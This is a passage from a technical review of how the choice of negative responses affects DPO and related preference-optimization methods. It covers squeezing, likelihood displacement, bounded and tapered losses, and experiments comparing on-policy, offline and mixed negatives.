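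Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the gradients are small for every pair, they therefore slow training less than they would under plain gradient descent. But if some pairs in a batch still have large gradients, Adam scales the update to those, and the easy pairs contribute little.

### A cost that no optimizer can remove

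Better optimization steps cannot make up for information missing from the samples. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) proved that the number of samples NCE needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$, whatever the optimizer. Their noise is Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data, a common choice. The coordinates of their data are independent, each with density proportional to $e^{-x^4/\sigma^4}$.

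In one dimension, the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Their Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap, is about 0.99. But the coefficients multiply across independent coordinates, so the coefficient is 0.38 for 100 dimensions and 0.00007 for 1,000. Lee and colleagues show that when the sample size $n$ is large, the mean squared error of NCE is at least $e^{cd}/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a positive constant. In simulations with 500 samples and between 70 and 120 dimensions, the logarithm of the error rose almost linearly with the number of dimensions.

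The theorem covers one family of distributions and one kind of noise. Chehab and colleagues derived an optimal noise distribution that also differs from the data distribution but overlaps with it enough to keep the error low.

### Bridging the gap

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, replace one easy classification task with several harder ones. They create intermediate distributions $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ between the data $p_0$ and the noise $p_m$, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

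$$\frac{p_0}{p_m}=\frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}.$$

In one test, the two distributions were Gaussians centred at zero, one a million times wider than the other. The telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues generally found that a single classifier failed when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence in the first test was only about 13 nats, so 20 is not a sharp threshold. In another test, with 320 dimensions, the telescoping method remained accurate up to 80 nats.

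They also modelled images of handwritten digits, scored in bits per dimension, where lower is better. With Gaussian noise, the score improved from 1.99 with a single ratio to 1.35 with telescoping. With realistic noise from a trained neural network, it improved only from 1.10 to 1.09. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that an invertible change of features leaves the ratio unchanged, so re-encoding the samples this way does not close the gap between the distributions.

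*Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski, 2023) explains why intermediate distributions help. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 10 apart, estimating the log of the normalizing constant with one classifier gives an error of at least $1.07\text{ million}/N$ by the paper's formulas, where $N$ is the total number of samples. Moving gradually along the geometric path $p_0^{1-t}p_1^{t}$, which here is a series of Gaussians whose means move from 0 to 10, reduces the error to about $100/N$.

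A path of mixtures can still have exponential error if the normalizing constant is unknown, because the two distributions are then mixed in the wrong proportions. With the correct proportions, the error can stop growing with distance. These results assume exact, independent samples from every intermediate distribution, which may be hard to obtain.

For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues build intermediate samples by replacing some components of one sample with components of another. Doing this with two written answers would usually produce nonsense that a classifier could easily distinguish from either answer. Responses from models of intermediate quality would be more natural intermediate samples. Regularly drawing new negatives from the current model has a similar effect, since the gap between negatives and chosen responses shrinks as that model approaches the source of the chosen responses.

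### A small difference over 400 tokens

Large gaps are common in text because log-probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose the chosen source assigns each token of a response a probability about 5 per cent higher than the negative source does, a difference of 0.05 nats. Over 400 tokens the log ratio is 20, so the chosen source is about 485 million times as likely to write the whole response.

With source-labelled pairs, the optimal DPO policy raises this ratio to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of the response relative to the reference policy must rise by 200 nats more than that of a response both sources are equally likely to write. For comparison, the policies in the PILAF experiments, which used judged pairs and the same $\beta$, ended with KL divergences of 12 to 35 nats.

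Training stops long before the policy moves 200 nats. A pair of those two responses has an ideal margin of 20. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 at first, but only 0.007 once the margin reaches 5. If nothing else about the gradient changed, plain gradient descent would take about three million times as long to reach 20 as to reach 5.

Nothing in the dataset stops the margin at 20 either. At the optimum, the pull from pairs labelled in the usual order balances the pull from pairs labelled in reverse. With a log ratio of 20, only one pair in 485 million is reversed, so a dataset of 200,000 pairs will almost certainly have none. The loss on that dataset then has no minimum, and where training ends depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the value of $\beta$.

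The theorem's optimum therefore doesn't describe the trained model. What the model learns depends on which differences it can pick up first. If formatting or length alone produces a margin of 5, every other difference between the two responses gets about 1/75 of the weight it had at the start. A developer who pairs excellent reasoning with very poor reasoning may mostly teach the superficial differences.

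Closer negatives reduce this problem. If a tenth of the negatives came from the chosen source, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ could not exceed 10, and the 200 nats would fall to 23. Sampling negatives from the current model limits the ratio similarly once that model resembles the chosen source. Either change also alters the target. Mixing in a few close negatives also doesn't limit how far training can push down the responses typical of the weaker source.

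### Pushing down unlikely responses

Distant negatives cause a second problem because the probabilities in a softmax must add up to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of one option moves probability toward the option that is already most likely.

The effect follows from the gradient. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of option $y$ reduces its logit by $\eta(1-\pi(y))$ and raises the logit of every other option $i$ by $\eta\,\pi(i)$, so the most probable of these other options gets the largest increase. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$.

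| Option | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.110 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but B and C together lose 7.5 points to A. Pushing down B takes only 2 points from C and D. Ren (2025) notes that squeezing is inevitable with a softmax and gets stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely, which makes it a particular risk with off-policy negatives.

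DPO also raises the chosen response. If both responses were options in the same softmax, the extra terms would cancel and only two logits would change, as in the one-logit-per-response models discussed earlier. But a language model generates one token at a time, and after the first token at which two responses differ, it predicts the rest of each response from different preceding text. The downward push on the negative's later tokens therefore has no matching upward push in the same softmax, and squeezing can affect most of a long response. Shared parameters can then spread the effect to other text.

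*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives whose gradients DPO doesn't suppress enough. DPO's weight depends on how far the two responses have moved from the reference policy, not on how probable they are. A negative with a log-probability of −600 therefore starts with the same weight as one with −200. At $\beta=0.1$, the negative's log-probability has to fall by 46 nats relative to that of the chosen response before the weight drops to 1 per cent.

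This mechanism is a reason to use on-policy negatives, which are already fairly likely under the model. A developer who needs offline negatives can first fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which makes the negatives more likely before DPO begins.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses squeezing in a classifier with fixed features and notes that several of the same phenomena occur in real language models. The size of the effect over a whole training run is less clear. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, 2026) argue that results about a single negative step can mislead when the model is also training on chosen responses.

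To separate the two influences, they collected the final model's responses to new prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints. At each one, they measured whether the gradient from the chosen responses, and separately the gradient from the negatives, made those final responses more likely. Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, gave different results for two sets of prompts:

- For new UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen responses drove the model toward its final answers, and the negatives had no clear effect in that direction.
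- For prompts from HH-RLHF, the negatives at first pushed the model away from its final answers. Later the roles reversed, and the negatives drove the model toward those answers while the chosen responses pushed against them.

Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. Squeezing may therefore matter most late in training and on prompts unlike those in the dataset. The method measures which gradients led to the final answers, not whether those answers were good.

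### Limiting the push

Two recent methods weaken the push on negatives that the model has already made unlikely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, start from the fact that the DPO loss can approach zero by making the negative vanish, whatever happens to the chosen response. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the negative's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

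The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which limits how much the loss can be reduced by lowering the negative's probability alone. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the negative, and training lowers them to 0.04 and 0.0001. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the chosen response has become ten times less likely. With $\lambda=0.5$, the Bounded-DPO loss rises to 0.78. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability.

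An older remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response. Cho and colleagues note that at common settings ($\beta=0.1$ and a coefficient of 1 on the extra term), the gradient of that term with respect to the chosen response's log-probability is at least ten times as large as DPO's. In their experiments, which included a toy task with four prompts and four responses per prompt, Bounded-DPO did better than DPO both with and without this term.

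The bound has two drawbacks. It applies to the probability of the whole response, so it takes effect quickly on long ones. With $\lambda=0.5$, once a 400-token negative has lost 5 nats, or 0.0125 per token, Bounded-DPO pushes its probability down less than 1 per cent as hard as DPO would at the same pair weight. Training then depends almost entirely on the chosen responses. Bounded-DPO also does not recover the right policy from judged pairs, as DPO does. For example, with a uniform reference, $\beta=1$ and a judge that prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time, DPO gives A a probability of 0.80, but Bounded-DPO with $\lambda=0.5$ gives it 0.76.

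Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, study what happens when training reuses the same off-policy negatives many times. They define a response's remoteness as $-\log\pi_\theta$, so a less likely response is more remote. Each negative update makes the response more remote but doesn't weaken the next update, because in a softmax the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the response's own logit is $1-\pi_\theta$, which approaches one as the probability approaches zero. If nothing offsets them, repeated updates of constant strength make the response's probability decay exponentially.

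Whether training settles depends on $\rho$, the total weight on negatives divided by the total weight on positive examples. Suppose the positive examples alone would give A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the negatives have the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At $\rho=0.5$, training settles at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is further from the negatives. Above $\rho\approx0.83$, A's probability would have to be below zero, so no stable policy exists. At $\rho=1$, the policy drifts indefinitely unless the positive and negative averages are the same.

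DPO weights the two responses in a pair equally, which corresponds to $\rho=1$. Huo and colleagues assume fixed weights, whereas DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows. For distant source-labelled pairs, the shrinking weights slow the drift, but it continues if no pairs are reversed.

Their method, DRPO, leaves a negative's weight unchanged up to a threshold $\tau$, then reduces it exponentially as the negative becomes more remote. With this weighting, the probability of a repeatedly reused negative decays polynomially instead of exponentially. Huo and colleagues also varied the strength of negative updates in controlled experiments and found that moderate updates could improve reward on new data, so removing the negatives altogether may discard useful information.

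For language models, a threshold applied to whole responses has to account for length. A 400-token response averaging one nat per token has a remoteness of 400 even if the model has just written it. Fresh on-policy negatives reduce the need for tapering because training has not yet lowered their probability.

### Pairs that are too similar

The chosen response can also become less likely because the negative resembles it too closely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen response's probability falls while the loss improves. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good response, but the probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning.

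They demonstrated this with one-word answers. They briefly fine-tuned each model, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words with a different meaning that rose |
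|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the displacement was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The harmful displacement came from word pairs with similar meanings.

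These results come from the way the model represents words. Squeezing can't explain them, because both words are options in the same softmax. The model computes a word's logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the preceding text, by the word's output vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's output vector minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two output vectors have in common cancels.

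For example, suppose each word's output vector has two coordinates, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how plain it is. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), so the update moves the hidden vector toward affirmative and plain words. Each step of (1, 1) leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the starting probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, two steps reduce "No" to 0.13 and raise "Yes" to 0.87. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real training also changes the output vectors, which raises "No" directly and can offset some of this effect.

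For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\|S^+\|^2,$$

and a higher value means a greater risk of displacement. The measure uses sums, not averages, so length matters. If every hidden vector were the same, the score would be positive whenever the negative was longer than the chosen response. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which a real network doesn't allow. Even so, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, while other similarity measures did not.

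Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term. In *SquaredPO*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues instead change the loss, replacing the KL penalty behind DPO with other divergences chosen to resist displacement.

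On-policy sampling makes overly similar pairs more common. If a model refuses 74.4 per cent of unsafe requests, two independent responses to the same unsafe prompt will both be refusals at least 55 per cent of the time on average. A judge can still choose the better refusal, but training on that pair pushes refusals down as well as up. The near-copies in the MC-PO experiments, which differed from the chosen response by two swapped tokens, were a more extreme case.

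A developer can keep on-policy negatives and remove the pairs in which both responses refuse. At most 38 per cent of pairs would contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the developer would need to sample more. But the model still gives compliant answers about a quarter of the time, so the negatives are neither distant nor near-copies of the chosen responses.

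## Experiments on on-policy, offline and mixed negatives

Comparisons of on-policy with offline training usually change both responses in a pair. Pan and colleagues instead varied one side at a time.

### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT and collected five responses to each prompt from various models. They scored the responses with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers from best to worst. In one series of DPO runs, they always chose the best response and varied the rejected one. In another, they always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one. All runs used the same prompts, training settings and $\beta=0.1$.

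The table shows results for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The last column is the plain average of AlpacaEval 2, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

| Chosen / negative | Mean rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best / high | −0.93 / −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 / −4.18 | 34.2 | 62.8 |
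| Best / low | −0.93 / −4.90 | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 / −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| High / worst | −3.22 / −8.54 | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 / −8.54 | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 / −8.54 | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the negative moved it by only 2.9, even though the negatives varied more in mean reward. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response largely determines performance and that scores don't rise or fall steadily with the quality of the negative.

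The UltraFeedback results are less one-sided than that. AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all improved with each step down in the negative's quality. Changing the negative changed the five-test average by 2.3 points, about half as much as changing the chosen response did. Pairing a high-tier response with the worst one gave a slightly better average than pairing the best with a high-tier one. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset of about 4,600 prompts, the negatives mattered less. AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 with no clear trend as the negative changed, while changing the chosen response moved it from 15.2 to 20.9.

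With a perfect Bradley-Terry judge, full coverage and a sufficiently flexible policy, neither change should affect DPO's optimal policy, but these datasets lack full coverage. When the chosen response comes from the low tier, the best responses never appear in a pair, so DPO can favour them only through shared parameters. The importance of the chosen response therefore fits the coverage theory, but it does not follow from the formula for source-labelled pairs, which weights $\log\pi_w$ and $\log\pi_l$ equally.

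Pan and colleagues also tested whether the size of the reward gap matters. A large-gap dataset, with mean rewards of −2.98 for chosen responses and −6.53 for rejected ones, gave a win rate of 33.0. A small-gap dataset, with means of −3.56 and −4.90, gave 28.4. They describe chosen quality as constant, but it differs by 0.58 between the two datasets. A third dataset combined the chosen responses of the large-gap set with the negatives of the small-gap set and scored 31.6. Better chosen responses therefore account for 3.2 of the 4.6 points, and worse negatives for the other 1.4. Replacing the negatives in the small-gap set with worse ones widened the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 but added only 0.8 points.

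### Adding the model's own responses

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced part of the offline data. For 10 or 20 per cent of the prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses and the reward model picked the best. This response replaced the negative if it scored below the existing chosen response. If it scored higher, it became the chosen response and the old chosen response became the negative. Each altered pair therefore contains exactly one response from the model, which can be either the chosen response or the negative, although the paper's main text describes only the negatives as on-policy.

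| On-policy share | Good chosen: AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Poor chosen: AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

With good chosen responses, altering a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate by 4.9 points, more than any change of offline negatives did. With poor chosen responses, the reported gain was 1.9 points, but the baseline may be wrong. Its score of 25.8 matches the earlier run with low-tier chosen responses, while the mean reward reported for its chosen responses matches the medium tier. The medium-tier run scored 26.7, and using that score as the baseline would reduce the gain to 1.0 point.

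The gain with good chosen responses could come from the swaps, which improved some of the chosen responses. It could also come from the altered pairs comparing the model's responses directly with those of other models, which provides the link between sources that is needed under the comparison-graph theory. The reward statistics that Pan and colleagues give for the mixed datasets are those of the original offline pairs, so they don't show how often the swaps occurred.

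*AIR* (2025) describes a more direct test of the link, using the same starting model. Each instruction had four annotated responses from that model and four from other models. Every strategy used four pairs per instruction with the same distribution of score margins, so neither the number of pairs nor the margins could explain the result. Pairing one on-policy response with each of the four offline ones worked best, scoring 1.38 points higher than using only offline responses and 2.56 higher than using only on-policy ones.

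Those four pairs connect five responses across both sources, while the single-source strategies never compare the sources with each other. Another strategy chose four of the ten possible pairs among five such responses. Four random pairs connect all five responses only about 60 per cent of the time, and this strategy also did worse. The result supports the link theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the chosen responses also changed between strategies.

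### On-policy and offline pairs

Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate over whole datasets. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues argued that training should use the model's own samples. Tang and colleagues also found that on-policy data did better. As Li and Khashabi point out, however, Tajwar and colleagues worked in a controlled setting unlike ordinary language-model training, and Tang and colleagues found the smallest difference on general chat prompts.

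Li and Khashabi then compared on-policy, offline and mixed pairs, keeping the DPO loss, the reward model used as judge and the number of pairs fixed. Both responses in a pair came from the same source, and on-policy responses came from the starting model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training pairs | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
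|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Offline | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |
| Offline, with HyPO's KL penalty | 18.1 | 27.9 |

On-policy and offline pairs did about equally well overall, and the mixture beat both. The mixture also did best on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, where it beat on-policy training by 5.9 points for Tülu and 4.0 for Llama. Mixtures with other proportions did worse than an even split.

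This success is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the link theory, because mixing whole pairs never directly compares the two sources, although shared parameters may still connect them. The mixture may also have benefited from better text. In a separate test, its responses had a mean reward of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for responses sampled from Llama at temperature 1. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.7, so some of that difference may come from the temperature rather than the source.

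Other results from the same study also suggest that response quality matters. Li and Khashabi trained Llama on subsets of the offline pairs, selected by four rules. Except when they kept half of the data, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward beat choosing those the model found most probable, those with the largest reward gap, or those with the least similar responses. Mixing on-policy pairs with an equal number of the best offline pairs also did better than using unfiltered offline data.

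The averages combine tasks with opposite results. On-policy training put Llama 5.7 points ahead of offline training on AlpacaEval 2's mathematics prompts and 7.0 points ahead on coding, but 2.9 points behind on creative writing and 3.3 points behind on personal recommendations. Longer answers did not explain the pattern. Misspecification might, since people can disagree about a poem in ways that no single reward captures, and the source of the responses then affects the optimal policy. However, the theory doesn't predict that offline data would be better for such tasks.

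### How fresh the responses need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses. All the responses came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or its trained versions, so the experiment compares older and newer samples rather than text from unrelated models. Changing the update frequency changed both the chosen and the rejected responses. A program labelled the mathematics pairs, and a reward model labelled the chat pairs. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests in the table.

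| Copy updated | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | 47.4 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

Updating the copy worked much better than offline training, and on mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as every step. This agrees with the theory of repeated on-policy rounds, in which each batch only has to come from a better policy than the last. Updating less often also lets many machines generate responses in parallel between updates. On the chat task, where 100 steps is about three passes through the prompts, training with that interval was unstable.

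The offline runs had a disadvantage besides stale responses. The chat experiment trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. An offline run of that length would reuse the same pairs on each pass, while an online run would get new responses and labels. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best held-out reward, which limits the harm from repetition but doesn't give the offline run more information. The summarization test by Kim and colleagues had the same weakness.

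The reference policy may have differed too. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and, in others, updated it along with the copy of the model that generates responses. On mathematics, a fixed reference increased the risk that responses would become very short and less accurate. The earlier analysis showed that updating the reference has the same effect on the target as lowering $\beta$, so some of the online gain could come from a weaker pull toward the starting model.

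Length also complicates the chat results. Responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model favoured long answers. To counter this, the researchers chose checkpoints by length-normalized reward, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length. On mathematics, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell sharply in every run with updated samples. This fits the prediction that repeated rounds concentrate the policy, but the measurement could not have detected a similar fall in the offline run because all of that run's responses came from the starting model.

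On the mathematics task, pairing every correct response with every incorrect one made little difference compared with using one random pair, just as extra random negatives did little in the MC-PO experiments. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen response didn't help either. Lanchantin and colleagues say this is because the chosen responses had not become much less likely, which is what one would hope for with on-policy negatives.

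Selecting pairs carefully may also add little when the responses are freshly sampled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares online DPO runs that use the same prompts, starting policy and budget, and differ only in the judge and the rule for selecting pairs. Its conclusion that random selection is hard to beat is a reason not to expect large gains from samplers such as PILAF.

### Weak chosen responses and weaker negatives

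Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from responses worse than its own, so the quality of the chosen response does not set a ceiling. They propose that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model, even when imitating the chosen one would make it worse.

They first tested this with a harmless formatting feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per response before training.

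| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The results follow the source-labelled formula closely. When chosen and rejected responses both had three headings, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ did not favor changing the number of headings, and the model hardly changed it. When chosen responses always had three headings and rejected responses always had two, no reversed pairs limited the margin, and the model produced far more headings than any response in the data, turning nearly every word into one. The formula explains how a model can surpass its chosen responses and why the result may be undesirable.

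Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the Tülu 3 recipe, keeping its starting model and prompts. They generated the chosen responses with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and the rejected ones with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Generating the new responses took about 6 per cent of the original computation.

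Qwen-2.5-3B, which wrote the chosen responses, was weaker than the starting model on average but stronger in mathematics, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the starting model's 31.2. Pairs written by Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters give a clearer example of a model improving from a weaker model's responses. The larger Llama model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on the pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

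To test the effect of the size of the difference, the researchers trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses on a five-point scale. Performance improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Olmo 3 recipe has a much wider gap, preferring responses from a 32-billion-parameter model over those from a 0.6-billion one. These results suggest that such a wide gap may not be necessary, although Olmo 3's models and tasks are different.

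Pairings that share the same larger model have the same chosen responses and differ only in their negatives. With chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model, negatives from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models left the trained model worse than it started, while negatives from any model smaller than these improved it. In the two harmful cases, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, as the analysis of overly similar pairs would predict. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of good responses that the model should have kept.

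The quality of the chosen responses still mattered in these experiments, but only up to about the level of the starting model. Geng and colleagues took the best result over all possible negatives for each chosen model. The gains were smaller when the chosen model was much weaker than the starting model, and hardly increased once the two were about equally good. Pan and colleagues used the same starting model and saw continued gains from better chosen responses. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, because Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of Geng and colleagues' eleven benchmarks. Pan and colleagues also held the negatives fixed instead of selecting the best ones for each chosen model.

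The source labels on the Qwen pairs always mark the larger model's response as better, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed in 80.5 per cent of pairs. Replacing the source labels with GPT-4o's choices changed the eleven-test average only from 63.4 to 62.9, but it raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered the MATH score from 42.6 to 40.6. These shifts on individual tests are consistent with the theoretical result that the two kinds of label have different optimal policies.

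### Why the difference can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. A student classifier has parameters $\theta_0$, the true classifier has parameters $\theta^*$, and accuracy depends only on the angle between them. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, supply the chosen and rejected labels. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average update points along

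$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

If the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, $v$ has a positive component along $\theta^*$, even when both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' mistakes also push the student in irrelevant directions. In high dimensions, those directions are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own mistakes, so a short period of training helps.

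The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Suppose the student is 79.5 per cent accurate, the teachers are 63.1 and 56.4 per cent accurate, and all their errors are perpendicular. If the student starts with parameters of length one, following $v$ raises its accuracy to at most 79.6 per cent. Continuing indefinitely would lower it to 54.7 per cent, because the difference between two poor teachers would come to dominate the student's parameters. The theorem therefore requires training to stop early. DPO's shrinking weights slow this drift but don't always prevent it, as the bold headings showed.

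### Penalizing the reference model's own answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, keeps the offline pairs unchanged and adds the reference model's greedy response as an extra negative. The reference model produces this response by taking the most probable token at every step, and nobody judges whether it is good. The method, DPOP, lowers the greedy response's probability only while the trained model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one.

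DPOP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.8 with DPO to 46.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9 to 78.2 for Gemma-2-9B-it. The gain depended heavily on the form of the penalty. On Llama, the best version used the average log-probability per token, while an older "unlikelihood" penalty gave 41.4, slightly below ordinary DPO. Sun ranked the settings by the same AlpacaEval 2 scores used for the main comparison, so the reported gains may be overstated.

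Using extra negatives from the reference model is plausible in theory. They are likely responses, so pushing them down causes less squeezing than pushing down an improbable response from another model. But they can be better than the chosen response, and a penalty based on source applies to them regardless of quality. Sun acknowledges that some of them may be worth preserving.

Whether the penalty is active also depends on length, because the condition compares total log-probabilities without subtracting those of the reference policy. Suppose the chosen response has 500 tokens, the rejected one has 400, and each token averages −1 nat. The chosen response's log-probability is then 100 nats lower, so the penalty is active however well the model has learned the preference. In the best-performing version, the penalty also grows with that difference. DPOP's responses were longer than DPO's, by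 8 per cent for Llama and 4 per cent for Gemma, so length may contribute to the gains despite AlpacaEval's length correction.

### Near-correct and clearly invalid reasoning

Reasoning tasks make it possible to vary how a negative is wrong. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, did this with a regression loss instead of DPO. Each response has a reward $r$ from a program that checks the answer. Up to a constant factor, training minimizes the squared gap between the implicit reward and a target:

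$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\hat Z(x)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat Z$ is an estimate of the normalizing constant from 24 reference responses. The target for a response is the same whichever model wrote it. It is also finite, so unlike DPO on pairs that are never reversed, this loss does not keep pushing a negative down. With $\beta=0.2$ and a reference model that is right half the time and otherwise earns a reward of zero, a correct response should become about twice as probable and a wrong one about 75 times less probable.

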